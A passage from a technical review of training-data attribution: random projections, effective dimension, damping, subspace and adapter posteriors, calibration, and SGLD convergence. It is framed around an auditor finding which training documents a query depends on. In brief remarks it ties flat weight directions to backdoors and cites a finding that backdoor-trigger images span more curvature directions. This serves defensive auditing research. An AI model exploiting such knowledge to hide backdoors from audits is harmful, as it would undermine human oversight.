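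Hu and colleagues prove that, without damping, projection leaves the scores unchanged if and only if it never maps two different vectors in the range of $F$ to the same vector. The range is the set of directions in which $F$ has curvature. For the empirical Fisher, it is the span of the training gradients. This condition requires at least as many dimensions $m$ as the rank of $F$. With fewer, some non-zero gradient in the range is projected to zero, and its score with itself becomes zero instead of positive, so no error bound proportional to the true score is possible. In large networks the rank is usually close to the number of training examples, so a million documents would need about a million dimensions.

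### Counting only the directions that stand out

Damping changes the requirement. If a direction's curvature is far below $\lambda$, the damping dominates $F + \lambda I$ there, and even a large relative error in the curvature hardly affects the inverse. What matters is the effective dimension,

$$d_\lambda(F) = \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\lambda},$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the curvatures and $\lambda$ without a subscript is the damping. A direction much sharper than the damping counts as nearly 1, one equal to it counts as a half, and a much flatter one counts as almost nothing.

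A made-up spectrum of rank 5,000 has 10 directions of curvature 900, 100 of curvature 100, 1,000 of curvature 1 and 3,890 of curvature 0.01. The table shows how much each group contributes.

| Damping $\lambda$ | Curvature 900 | Curvature 100 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 99.0 | 500.0 | 38.5 | 648 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 50.0 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 69 |
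| 10,000 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

Hu and colleagues prove that if $m$ is at least a constant times $(d_\lambda(F) + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every pair of gradients in the range of $F$ satisfies

$$|\text{projected score} - \text{full score}| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\sqrt{g_q^\top F^{-1} g_q}\;\sqrt{g_i^\top F^{-1} g_i}.$$

($F^{-1}$ is the pseudoinverse if $F$ has no ordinary inverse.) The full and projected scores both include damping, but the square roots on the right do not, so the bound is weak for gradients in flat directions. Suppose a query and its source overlap only in a direction of curvature 0.01, where each gradient has a component of 2, and the damping is 1. Their true score is 3.96, while the bound on the error is $400\varepsilon$. To keep the bound below the score, $\varepsilon$ would have to be under 0.01, which multiplies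 the required number of dimensions by more than 10,000. The actual error would usually be far smaller, about 3% for 2,000 random directions if the damping dominates the curvature, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

They also show that, up to a constant factor, no general guarantee for Gaussian projections can require fewer than $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions. In their hard case, $k$ directions have curvature equal to the damping and all the others are much flatter, so the effective dimension is about $k/2$. If $m$ is below $k/\varepsilon^2$, with probability at least 1/32 some gradient's score with itself is wrong by at least $\varepsilon/32$ of its undamped value.

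In the proof, that gradient is chosen to fit a known projection, but an auditor's data are not. An auditor who draws the subspace without reference to the documents is unlikely to hit the worst case for any one pair. With a million documents, though, there are many chances for a bad error.

### Ten to a hundred times the effective dimension

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on three small models: logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), and a ResNet-9 on a two-class version of CIFAR (small colour photographs). Each had 5,000 training and 500 test examples, and they repeated every measurement with five random projections. The curvature fell off quickly in all three, so the effective dimension was often far below the maximum rank of 5,000. They divided each score's error by the two square roots in the theorem and tracked the 95th percentile.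 Once $m$ reached roughly the effective dimension, the error began to fall about as predicted.

They found that setting $m$ to between 10 and 100 times the effective dimension was enough to get close to the best attainable LDS. For the made-up spectrum with a damping of 100, that is roughly 700 to 7,000 directions. With a damping of 1, it is 6,500 to 65,000, which is more than the rank of the matrix, so the rule offers no saving.

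Heavier damping kept reducing the error in the projected scores, but the LDS peaked at an intermediate value. This is partly because of how they measure the error. More damping pushes both the full and the projected score towards zero, while the undamped square roots in the error measure stay the same, so the error falls even if the scores have become less useful. They recommend first choosing the damping that maximises the LDS on a small validation set with a large $m$, then working out how many dimensions that damping needs. An auditor of a large language model may be unable to do the retraining this requires. They also note evidence from other work that the flat directions, which heavy damping makes safe to discard, may be important for predicting retraining.

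A factorised projection needs more dimensions. K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, represents a layer's curvature as the Kronecker product of an input-side matrix and an output-side matrix. A factorised projection compresses each side separately, which saves a lot of memory and compute. But each side needs dimensions in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the total, which is their product, grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this factor is 10,000, compared with 100 for a projection that isn't factorised.

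An adapter with a frozen random $A$ compresses only the input side. Under K-FAC curvature, the same proof requires the adapter's rank to be some constant factor larger than the input-side matrix's effective dimension. If that factor were also at least 10, rank 16 would be enough only for an effective dimension of 1.6 or less. The experiments did not test this case, so this is only a rough guide, but a single fresh adapter seems to be a very small random subspace.

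### A smaller subspace acts like heavier damping

With too few dimensions, the scores do not simply turn into noise. LeJeune, Patil and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotics of the Sketched Pseudoinverse*, found what they approach instead. For large matrices, and for gradients that do not depend on the projection, the projected score with damping $\lambda$ behaves like the full score with a heavier damping $\mu$, where

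$$\lambda = \mu\left(1 - \frac{d_\mu(F)}{m}\right).$$

For the made-up spectrum with $\lambda = 1$, a random subspace of $m = 2{,}000$ dimensions acts like a damping $\mu$ of about 1.4. This rises to 3.3 with 500 dimensions and 48 with 100. With no explicit damping and $m$ below the rank, $\mu$ is the value that makes the effective dimension equal to $m$.

So even without random error, a small subspace gives a different ranking from the full weight space, closer to the one an auditor would get by raising $\gamma$. Averaging over several random subspaces reduces the random error but does not remove this extra damping.

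It also helps explain why TRAK's LDS sometimes falls as the number of projected dimensions rises. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the LDS with 50 retrained models per experiment and found that TRAK did badly with 8,192 dimensions when the damping was low. Once they tuned the damping, more dimensions gave a better LDS. They attribute this to the projected curvature matrix getting closer to singular as the dimension rises. The formula above is consistent with their explanation, since projecting to fewer dimensions itself adds some damping, which the user has to supply when the projection is larger.

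### How to damp a thousand times too much

The penalty applies to $z$ in the theorems but to distance in weight space in the local posterior, so an auditor who keeps the same $\gamma$ when switching to a random subspace will get far more damping than intended.

Each column of $P$ has $d$ entries with variance $1/m$, so its squared length is about $d/m$. When $m$ is much smaller than $d$, the columns are also nearly perpendicular. This gives

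$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w-w_0\|^2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|Pz\|^2 \approx \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\frac{d}{m}\,\|z\|^2 ,$$

so a penalty of $\gamma$ on the weights acts like a penalty of $\gamma d/m$ on $z$. With $d = 2{,}000{,}000$ and $m = 2{,}000$, the damping is a thousand times stronger.

Rescaling the columns to length 1, as Izmailov and colleagues do, does not avoid the problem. The penalty on $z$ is then $\gamma$, but the curvature in the subspace is a thousand times weaker than with the columns in the theorems, so the ratio of penalty to curvature is unchanged.

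In the earlier example, with the damping $\gamma$ at 100, a gradient overlap counted about a hundred times more in the flat direction than in the sharp one. With $\gamma$ at 100,000, it counts only 1.1 times more, so the ranking is little more than a comparison of raw gradients.

This mistake is easy to miss because it makes the theory look more favourable. In the made-up spectrum, a $\gamma$ of 1 turns into a damping of 1,000, and the effective dimension drops from 648 to 15. Two thousand directions then look like plenty, but they preserve very well the score for a damping of 1,000 instead of the intended one.

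The remedy is to multiply the weight-space penalty by $m/d$, which here means using $\gamma/1{,}000$. Despite the weaker penalty, where the loss is flat the sampler moves about as far from the trained weights as the full-weight sampler does, with an expected squared distance of about $d/\gamma$ in both cases. For an adapter with a frozen random $A$, the corresponding factor is the rank divided by the input width, or 1/256 for rank 16 and a width of 4,096.

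This correction applies only to random subspaces. If the auditor samples a whole layer or a set of Hessian eigenvectors, the directions keep their full curvature, and dividing $\gamma$ by a thousand would make the damping much too weak.

### Queries unlike the training data

The guarantee based on effective dimension assumes that both gradients lie in the range of $F$. When $F$ is the empirical Fisher, this holds for every training gradient, but the gradient of a query that was not in the training set may lie partly outside that range.

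That outside part should contribute nothing. It is perpendicular to every training gradient, and $(F+\lambda I)^{-1}$ does not mix directions inside the range with directions outside it. But two perpendicular vectors are usually no longer quite perpendicular after a random projection, so the projected score picks up a false contribution, which Hu and colleagues call leakage. Writing $g_\perp$ for the part of the query's gradient outside the range and $\|F\|$ for the largest curvature, they bound it by

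$$\varepsilon\,\|g_i\|\,\|g_\perp\|\left(\frac1\lambda+\frac{2\|F\|}{\lambda^2}\right).$$

Here $m$ must be proportional to the full rank divided by $\varepsilon^2$, even with damping. The number of queries affects $m$ much less, because it enters the bound only through its logarithm. The bound is also very loose. With a largest curvature of 900 and a damping of 1, the factor in brackets is 1,801. In the paper's experiments, the leakage seemed to fall quickly as $m$ grew, so the bound may be far too pessimistic, but those models were trained on only 5,000 examples.

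### Small errors at the top of a long list

Even if the error in every score is tightly bounded, an auditor may read different documents, because a long list has many documents with nearly equal scores and small errors can reorder them.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) finds that projection can change TRAK's exact ranking substantially, but that examples with a very large influence remain separate from those with a small one. Its main theorems are for models with fewer parameters than training examples. The separation narrows because going from $d$ dimensions to $m$ multiplies the typical size of a score by about $m/d$ when the query is itself the training example, but by about $\sqrt{m/d}$ when the two are unrelated. A hundredfold compression therefore makes the ratio between the two kinds of score about ten times smaller.

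Whether the remaining gap is enough depends on how many unrelated documents there are. Suppose every gradient has length 1, the damping is 1 and the curvature is negligible. The source has a true score of 0.08, and a million unrelated documents have true scores of zero. A random subspace of 2,000 dimensions adds an error to each score with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2000}$, or about 0.022. Even if the source's own score is exact, about 170 unrelated documents will outrank it by chance. An auditor who reads the top 100 would therefore miss the source, even though nearly all the errors are tiny and the largest is only about 0.11. With 20,000 dimensions, the source would almost certainly come first.

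Full-weight sampling has a similar problem. Estimating a covariance from $N$ independent draws is a kind of random projection onto $N$ dimensions, and in this example it produces errors with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt N$. With only 2,000 independent draws, the source will not stay at the top even if the sampler moves every weight. Making the subspace dimension much larger than the number of independent draws therefore barely reduces the total random error, although it still reduces the extra damping.

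### Subspaces and losses outside the theory

All these results require the directions to be chosen at random, without regard to curvature. They do not apply to a fixed layer, to the sharpest Hessian eigenvectors, or to the main directions of the training trajectory, which Izmailov and colleagues expect to include many of the sharp ones. A random subspace captures a little of every direction, and its errors tend to average out as $m$ grows. But a subspace of sharp directions omits the flat ones, so adding more sharp directions need not recover a source that overlaps with the query in a flat direction, as in the earlier three-direction example. The theory also does not cover EK-FAC, because its eigenvalue correction breaks the structure that the proofs for factorised projections rely on.

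The equivalence with sampling also requires a quadratic loss. Izmailov and colleagues describe the log likelihood in random subspaces as approximately quadratic, which is some reassurance about the restricted sampler but less about how it compares with full-weight sampling. A sampler that moves every weight may reach regions where the loss is far from quadratic. The random-subspace scores could then match the projected formula closely even though the full-weight scores do not match the full-weight formula.

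## Experiments on prediction and calibration

Researchers ran most experiments with restricted posteriors to make neural networks less confident when they are wrong, not to study attribution. They found that varying a tiny fraction of the weights often does this about as well as methods that use more compute. These results don't establish that a small subspace is enough for attribution, because the experiments test how much each prediction varies, while an attribution score depends on how two losses vary together.

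### Measuring confidence

A classifier gives every possible answer a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the answer it picks. It is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the test answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If a classifier answers 100 questions with confidence near 90% and gets 70 right, its ECE is about 20%.

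The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigned to the right answer. This term is 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9 and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. NLL also reflects accuracy, which ECE does not. A network that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

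A Bayesian neural network averages its predicted probabilities over many draws of the weights. The average is less confident than a single network's prediction where the draws disagree.

### Five directions out of millions

Izmailov and colleagues compared three kinds of subspace on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The random subspace had five dimensions. The principal-component subspace also had five, computed from the path that the weights took when training continued at a high learning rate. The curve subspace was a plane containing two separately trained networks and a path of low loss between them.

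With 50,000 training images and five numbers to determine, the posterior collapses almost to a point, and averaging over it changes almost nothing. The experiments therefore used a tempered posterior, with the likelihood raised to the power $1/T$. Cross-validation selected a temperature $T$ of 5,000 for the random and principal-component subspaces and 10,000 for the curve. At 5,000, the whole training set has the weight of ten images. Tempering this strongly would be a drastic step in attribution, because dividing $\beta$ by 5,000 and leaving the penalty alone gives the same ranking as multiplying $\gamma$ by 5,000.

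The table shows the NLL on CIFAR-100 for the trained weights and for four ways of adjusting their confidence. Temperature scaling divides the network's outputs by a single fitted number, which is different from tempering the posterior. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian over all the weights, using a late stretch of the training path. The subspace column shows the result for a Gaussian fitted within the principal-component subspace.

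| Network | Trained weights | Temperature scaling | Subspace | SWAG | K-FAC Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.278 | 1.039 | 0.990 | 0.948 | 1.192 |
| PreResNet-164 | 0.737 | 0.677 | 0.664 | 0.708 | 0.788 |
| WideResNet-28x10 | 0.668 | 0.613 | 0.605 | 0.608 | 0.769 |

Sampling in the subspace changed accuracy by no more than about half a percentage point, so its gains in NLL came from the posterior and not from better trained weights. In the table, the K-FAC Laplace networks were 1.5 to 2 points less accurate than the trained weights, which makes them a poor comparison. SWAG and K-FAC Laplace cover all the weights, but only with simplified Gaussians, and the experiments included no full-weight sampler.

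Temperature scaling achieved 82% to 87% of the subspace's improvement with one number, which cannot contain information about how two examples are related. Most of the benefit these benchmarks measure therefore doesn't require a good covariance matrix.

The choice of subspace also mattered, though how much is unclear. For PreResNet-164, the main results list NLLs of 0.686 for random directions, 0.665 for principal components and 0.649 for the curve. But the appendix lists the same 0.686 as a principal-component result, and the paper gives the number of dimensions as five in one place and ten in another. The curve subspace was the most accurate, at 81.6%, but it includes a second trained network, so some of its advantage probably comes from the extra training.

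The difference between principal components and random directions was clearer on a synthetic regression problem with data in three separate intervals. Uncertainty should grow away from the data, where many functions are possible. It did with ten principal components but hardly grew with ten random directions. The principal components probably include many sharp directions, so a subspace can do well on this kind of test and still leave out the flat directions that a backdoor might use.

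### Choosing individual weights

Daxberger and colleagues let a small set of individual weights vary and gave them a Laplace posterior with a full covariance matrix. They wanted the set whose posterior was closest to the full-weight posterior in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution's probability has to move to turn it into the other. Finding that set is too hard, because each weight's contribution depends on all the others. If the weights are treated as independent, the squared distance is the sum of the variances of the fixed weights, so the rule is to let the weights with the highest variance vary.

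In principle, this favours flat weights, since a weight can vary most where the loss constrains it least. But it may have favoured sharp weights in their largest experiment, where they switched to variances from SWAG after a diagonal Laplace approximation picked out dead units. SWAG variances measure how far each weight moved late in training, when the movement is probably mostly along sharp directions.

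That experiment used ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11,168,000 weights, and varied only 42,438 of them (0.38%). The covariance matrix for those weights took up about 7 gigabytes, while one for the whole network would have needed about 500 terabytes. The test data were rotated handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption. On the corrupted images, the subnetwork had a better log-likelihood than every alternative, including SWAG and an ensemble of five networks. On the digits, only one alternative, a variational method, did slightly better. Choosing the same number of weights at random worked substantially worse.

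The trained centre cannot explain these gains over the original network, because the method linearises the network around its trained weights and so picks the same answers as before, changing only their probabilities. But all the alternatives tested on ResNet-18 were approximations that were feasible to compute for a network of that size. Only much smaller networks were compared with a full covariance matrix. In one with 2,600 weights, the subnetworks preserved more of the full posterior's uncertainty between two clusters of data than a diagonal approximation over every weight did. In networks with up to roughly 10,000 weights, the log-likelihood on three of six tabular test sets rose abruptly as more weights were allowed to vary, then levelled off.

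### Comparisons with full-weight posteriors

A few other researchers have compared restricted posteriors directly with full-weight ones. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an accurate but compute-intensive sampler, on a regression problem with one input. It samples all the weights in one network and only those with the largest trained values in another, with a wider prior to compensate for the fixed weights. Both networks' predictions are suitably uncertain in the gap between the data. With a cruder variational posterior, varying only the output layer captures this uncertainty better than varying all the weights, so a full-weight method isn't automatically the better reference.

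*Bayesian Semi-structured Subspace Inference* (2024) studies models that add a neural network to ordinary regression terms. On a toy dataset, the posterior for the regression coefficients came to resemble the one from full-weight HMC as the subspace grew. This is a stronger result than good predictions, but it covers only a couple of coefficients in a small model.

The most relevant comparison for attribution is in Faller and Martin's *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025). They look for the subspace that best reproduces the full Laplace posterior's output covariance on a chosen set of inputs, including the covariance between outputs for different inputs. Where they could calculate it, the best subspace closely matched the full posterior with less than 1% of the dimensions and no tempering. They prove that this subspace exists and is unique, but finding it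 usually takes too much compute, so they also offer an approximation. The full posterior they compare against is still a Gaussian posterior for a linearised network, and a subspace that suits one set of inputs may not suit an unusual query.

### Bayesian adapters

For large language models, the usual starting point is Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It trains an adapter normally, then fits a Laplace approximation centred on the trained weights. Bayesian-LoRA, from Lin and colleagues, trains the distribution over the adapter's weights from the start. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

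| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 77.7% | 9.8% | 0.71 |
| LoRA with temperature scaling | 77.7% | 7.2% | 0.67 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 78.1% | 3.5% | 0.62 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 81.6% | 5.7% | 0.49 |

Laplace-LoRA's improvement comes from the posterior. Bayesian-LoRA had the best NLL, but it also answered nearly 4% more of the questions correctly, which suggests that its training found better mean weights. Comparing its averaged predictions with those of its mean weights alone would separate this effect from the effect of averaging. Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest ECE on only two of six question sets, and temperature scaling beat every Bayesian method on one of the other four.

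Calibration also got worse on unfamiliar subjects. After training on OpenBookQA, Bayesian-LoRA's ECE was 16.5% on law questions and 20.4% on engineering ones. Laplace-LoRA did worse on law, at 23.9%, and better on engineering, at 12.8%.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) restrict the posterior much further by putting a small square matrix $R$ between the two thin matrices of an adapter and letting only $R$ vary. They usually take the thin matrices from the main singular vectors of the pretrained weights. On OpenBookQA with Llama-2-7B, their method at rank 32 reduced the ECE from 18.5% to 6.0%, using 0.4 million numbers to describe the posterior. Laplace-LoRA reduced it from 16.1% to 6.4% using 5.6 million. Accuracy changed by less than a percentage point in both cases, so here too the better calibration came from the posterior.

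Choosing good directions could improve accuracy more than doubling the rank. On two of the larger language tasks, singular vectors at rank 8 gave better accuracy than a fixed set of cosine waves at rank 16, and random directions at rank 8 did very badly. However, most of this difference probably comes from the trained centre. The thin matrices also stayed fixed during fine-tuning, so poor directions limited what the adapter could learn. An auditor who samples random directions around an already trained model would not have this problem.

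Neither team compared its method with a full-weight posterior. Their baselines were ordinary adapters, cheap adjustments such as temperature scaling, and other Bayesian adapters.

### Calibration does not settle the damping

To isolate the effect of the prior, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, on four text-classification tasks and varied only the prior precision, keeping the trained adapter and its Laplace fit the same. The precision mattered a lot when there was little training data. With 64 examples, choosing it by maximising the marginal likelihood, a standard method, gave a worse NLL than the pretrained model had before fine-tuning. Their own formula, which estimates the precision before fine-tuning, did better.

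Searching for the best precision on held-out data reduced the NLL by another 0.03 to 0.09, but temperature scaling shrank this gap to 0.01 or less once there were at least 256 examples. Their formula makes the precision inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, while the best value in the search was roughly inversely proportional to the rank itself. The ratio between the two precisions therefore changes by a factor of about four between ranks 4 and 64, yet with temperature scaling they predicted equally well at every rank.

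A fourfold change in the prior precision, the counterpart of $\gamma$, can change the attribution ranking. In the earlier example with three directions, raising $\gamma$ from 2 to 8 ranks the ordinary document above the source even when every direction can vary. Both settings could score the same on a calibration test, in which case the auditor could not use the test to choose between the two rankings.

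### The same confidence with a different ranking

The linearised model shows why good calibration does not guarantee a good ranking. Consider a network with one output that answers yes or no. A small change $\Delta$ in the weights changes the output for input $x$ by $J_x\Delta$, where $J_x$ is the output's gradient. If the weights have covariance $\Sigma$, the outputs for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ have covariance $C_{xx'} = J_x\Sigma J_{x'}^\top$. A standard approximation for the averaged prediction is

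$$p(\text{yes}\mid x) \approx \mathrm{logistic}\!\left(\frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{1+\pi C_{xx}/8}}\right),$$

where $f(x)$ is the output at the trained weights. More variance pulls the probability towards one half. The formula uses only $C_{xx}$, a diagonal entry of the matrix $C$. Daxberger and colleagues and Faller and Martin both use its version for several classes.

The gradient of an example's loss is its output gradient multiplied by $r_i$, the predicted probability of yes minus the correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). The covariance score is therefore

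$$g_q^\top\Sigma\,g_i = r_q\,r_i\,C_{qi},$$

which uses an off-diagonal entry. ECE and NLL judge each prediction separately, so they never test these entries.

Suppose a query and two training examples all have an output variance of 1 and the same error $r$. Under one posterior, the query has a covariance of 0.9 with the first example and 0.1 with the second. Under another posterior, these covariances are swapped. Both posteriors give identical predictions for every input, and so identical calibration, but they rank the two training examples in opposite orders.

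Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, tested how well models estimate correlations between predictions. They compared each model's estimates with the true correlations on synthetic data. They also used each model to choose new training examples that would improve predictions at given test points, a task that resembles attribution in reverse. The models differed significantly in how well they estimated correlations. The joint likelihood of several answers was a poor test of this because it depended too heavily on the variance of each answer. The correlations made a clear difference to it only after the researchers adjusted every model's individual predictions to match a common reference. The models were Gaussian processes and small Bayesian neural networks, so the results are evidence about how to measure correlations but don't show whether sampling only a subspace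 distorts them.

*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) shows that one approximate posterior can have a better test log-likelihood than another and still be further from the exact posterior.

Dubovik and colleagues provide a practical example with their adapters, although they ranked inputs by uncertainty, not training examples by influence. They fine-tuned models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, then checked whether uncertainty was higher on text from other tasks. Applying SWAG to an ordinary adapter generally improved calibration. But it gave text from another task more uncertainty than text from the grammar task only 44% or 48% of the time, depending on the other task, which is worse than guessing. The same adapter without a posterior did so 67% and 75% of the time.

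### Raising the temperature keeps the wrong order

In the example with three directions, raising the temperature of the whole restricted posterior corrects its overconfidence but leaves the wrong document ranked first. With $\gamma = 1$, the query's loss has a variance of 5.4 when all three directions vary and 1.4 when only the two sharpest do. Raising the temperature by a factor of 5.4/1.4, or about 3.9, restores the variance but also multiplies every score by 3.9. The ordinary document's score rises from 1.2 to 4.6, and the source's rises from 0.3 to 1.2.

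Tempering only the likelihood, as Izmailov and colleagues do, changes the two directions by different amounts. A temperature of about 4.3 restores the variance, and the scores become 4.8 and 1.1. But no temperature can put the source first, just as lowering $\gamma$ could not, because the source's overlap with the query lies mainly in the dropped direction.

Bad calibration does not prove that a ranking is wrong either. Shrinking every covariance by the same factor makes the network overconfident but leaves the order unchanged.

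### What calibration evidence can rule out

A sampler must at least pass a prediction test, which can detect serious sampling failures. If predictions averaged over the draws are much less accurate than those of the trained weights, the sampler has drawn networks that behave differently from the one being audited.

The variance of the query's own loss can be more informative, provided that nobody has adjusted the temperature or the penalty. To leading order, a restriction can only remove variance. If a restricted run and a full-weight run with the same penalty give the query's loss the same variance, then $g_q^\top D\,g_q = 0$, where $D$ is the covariance that the restriction leaves out. Because $D$ is positive semidefinite, $D\,g_q$ must also be zero, so every score for that query is exact. A restriction cannot produce the two posteriors with swapped covariances, because if it preserves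 all the variances, it also preserves all the covariances.

Even if the subspace keeps 99% of the query's loss variance, each covariance score can be wrong by up to 0.1 times the product of the standard deviations of the query's loss and the training example's loss, measured with all weights sampled. In the earlier example with a million documents, the source stood out by only 0.08 on that scale. Losing much of the variance suggests that the ranking may be bad but does not prove it, because the missing directions may not affect any training example's loss.

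A single direction can be enough for a good match. Sampling along $\Sigma g_q$ preserves all the query's variance, so it reproduces every full-weight score for that query to leading order. In the three-direction example, this direction is (0.1, 0.2, 2), and sampling along it alone gives the correct scores of 1.2 and 4.3. But finding it requires solving the same linear system as classical influence functions, after which there is little reason to sample.

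Published calibration results rarely show whether subspace sampling gives the same variance as full-weight sampling on an auditor's query. Researchers usually tune the prior or the temperature first, and they average over ordinary test inputs, while an auditor's query may be very unusual. An auditor would have to measure both variances on the query itself, using a full-weight run that had converged well enough to trust.

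## How exact full-weight sampling is

A full-weight run is only useful for checking a restricted one if it is accurate itself. The formulas in the earlier sections describe the full-weight posterior exactly, at least under the Gaussian approximation, but an auditor has only a few hundred or a few thousand draws, from chains that may not have had time to spread out.

### A few hundred draws span a few hundred directions

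Let $w_1,\dots,w_N$ be the draws and $\bar w$ their mean. If the losses are roughly linear over the sampled region, the estimated covariance score is $g_q^\top S\,g_i$, where

$$S = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(w_t-\bar w)(w_t-\bar w)^\top .$$

Each of the $N$ terms in $S$ has rank 1, so $S$ has rank at most $N$. The deviations add up to zero, so any one of them is determined by the others, and the rank is at most $N-1$.

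For their retraining tests on CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues ran four chains of 100 draws on a ResNet-9 with 1,972,792 weights. Their estimated covariance matrix therefore covered at most 399 directions, or 0.02% of the total. Any gradient perpendicular to all 399 would score zero with every query. Dropping the assumption of linear losses doesn't help, because each image still has a trace of only 400 numbers.

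By this count, a random subspace of 2,000 dimensions covers more directions than that full-weight run did. But independent draws from the full-weight posterior give a matrix $S$ that equals $\Sigma$ on average, so the errors have mean zero and shrink like $1/\sqrt N$ as the number of draws $N$ grows. Draws from a fixed subspace give $\Sigma_P$ on average, and more draws don't recover the missing part of the score, $g_q^\top D\,g_i$.

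In the earlier example with three directions and $\gamma = 1$, the source's true score is 4.3 and the ordinary document's is 1.2. A ranking based on ten independent full-weight draws puts the two in the wrong order about 2% of the time, and one based on fifty draws almost never does. If the sampler moves only in the two sharpest directions, more draws make the wrong order more likely.

### How much noise a ranking can take

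Suppose 100,000 documents are unrelated to the query, so their true correlations with the query's loss are all zero. The estimated correlations will still scatter around zero, and the auditor, who reads from the top of the list, will see the documents with the largest errors first.

| Independent draws | Standard error of a zero correlation | Largest of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.23 | about 0.8 |
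| 200 | 0.07 | about 0.30 |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | about 0.10 |

(This treats the errors as independent from one document to the next. Documents with similar gradients will have similar errors, which makes the maximum somewhat smaller.)

A source with a true correlation of 0.2 would stand out clearly after 2,000 independent draws and could easily disappear after 200.

Noise also limits how well any restricted ranking can agree with a full-weight one. If the true correlations vary across documents with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the full-weight run has 200 independent draws, the noise has about twice the variance of the signal. Scores from two such runs would correlate at only about 0.33, and even perfect, noise-free scores would correlate with those from either run at about 0.58. A researcher who got 0.58 from a subspace might blame the subspace for a disagreement that came entirely from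 noise in the full-weight run. Repeating the full-weight run with a new seed would show how much agreement is possible.

### Chains that stop too early

Successive SGLD draws are not independent, because each one is a small step from the last. In a direction where the training loss is flat, only the quadratic penalty pulls the weights back. Each step multiplies the displacement by $1-\epsilon\gamma/2$ and adds noise of variance $\epsilon$, so the effect of the starting point fades over a relaxation time of about $2/(\epsilon\gamma)$ steps. In a sharper direction, $\beta\lambda_k+\gamma$ replaces $\gamma$, so the relaxation time is shorter.

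Every chain starts at the trained weights, with a displacement of zero. After $t$ steps, the variance in a flat direction has reached only

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac{\epsilon\gamma}{2}\big)^{2t}\Big),$$

apart from a small correction for the step size. The table applies this to the settings that Kreer and colleagues list. The last column is the expected sample variance in a flat direction, pooled over all the chains, as a share of the correct value $1/\gamma$.

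| Run | Relaxation time (steps) | Chains × draws | Burn-in (steps) | Flat variance captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images | 20 | 15 × 1,000 | 10 | about 100% |
| CIFAR-10 retraining | 20 | 4 × 100 | 0 | 85% |
| Pythia-14M retraining | 20 | 4 × 300 | 150 | 99% |
| Pythia-2.8B, main language run | 357 | 5 × 1,000 | 100 | 82% |
| Pythia models, scaling run | 1,333 | 4 × 500 | 0 | 25% |

The scaling run's chains were less than half as long as the relaxation time, so its scores would make a poor reference for flat directions. This does not undermine the run's main result, because the run was meant to compare its compute and memory use with EK-FAC's.

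In the example with three directions, capturing a quarter of the flat variance cuts the source's lead over the ordinary document from 3.1 to about 0.1. A chain that stops early acts like one with heavier damping, much as a small random subspace does. Stopping early is less drastic than sampling only sharp directions, which would remove the flat contribution, but it lowers the scores of the same documents, and they may be the ones an auditor is looking for. In a small image classifier with about 12,500 weights, Keenan and colleagues found that the 208 sharpest directions held 90% of the gradient energy of clean images, while images with a backdoor trigger required 1,605 directions to reach the same share.

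Long relaxation times also reduce the number of independent draws. For two losses that vary only in flat directions, the 400 CIFAR-10 draws are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and the 5,000 draws of the main language run to roughly 15. According to the noise table above, rankings based on so few draws would be close to useless. Yet the CIFAR-10 scores predicted retraining about as well as EK-FAC's did. Perhaps most of the variation in those losses came from sharper directions, where the chains mix faster. The LDS also tolerates noise in individual scores, because it sums the scores of thousands of images, which lets their errors cancel.

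All these figures assume plain SGLD. Kreer and colleagues write that they used the plain update, and they label none of their runs as preconditioned, though they also report that preconditioning works better over a wider range of settings. Luo and colleagues used preconditioning for their correlation scores. The usual version, RMSProp, divides each weight's step size by a running estimate of its typical gradient size. If that estimate is 0.01, the weight's step size is about a hundred times larger and its relaxation time about a hundred times shorter. The loss is often flat along weights with small gradients, so this could fix much of the problem.

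### Why flat directions are slow

One might simply take larger steps, but the sharpest direction sets a limit. Write $M_k = \beta\lambda_k+\gamma$ for the total pull in direction $k$. With step size $\epsilon$, the chain settles to a variance of

$$\frac{1}{M_k\,(1-\epsilon M_k/4)}$$

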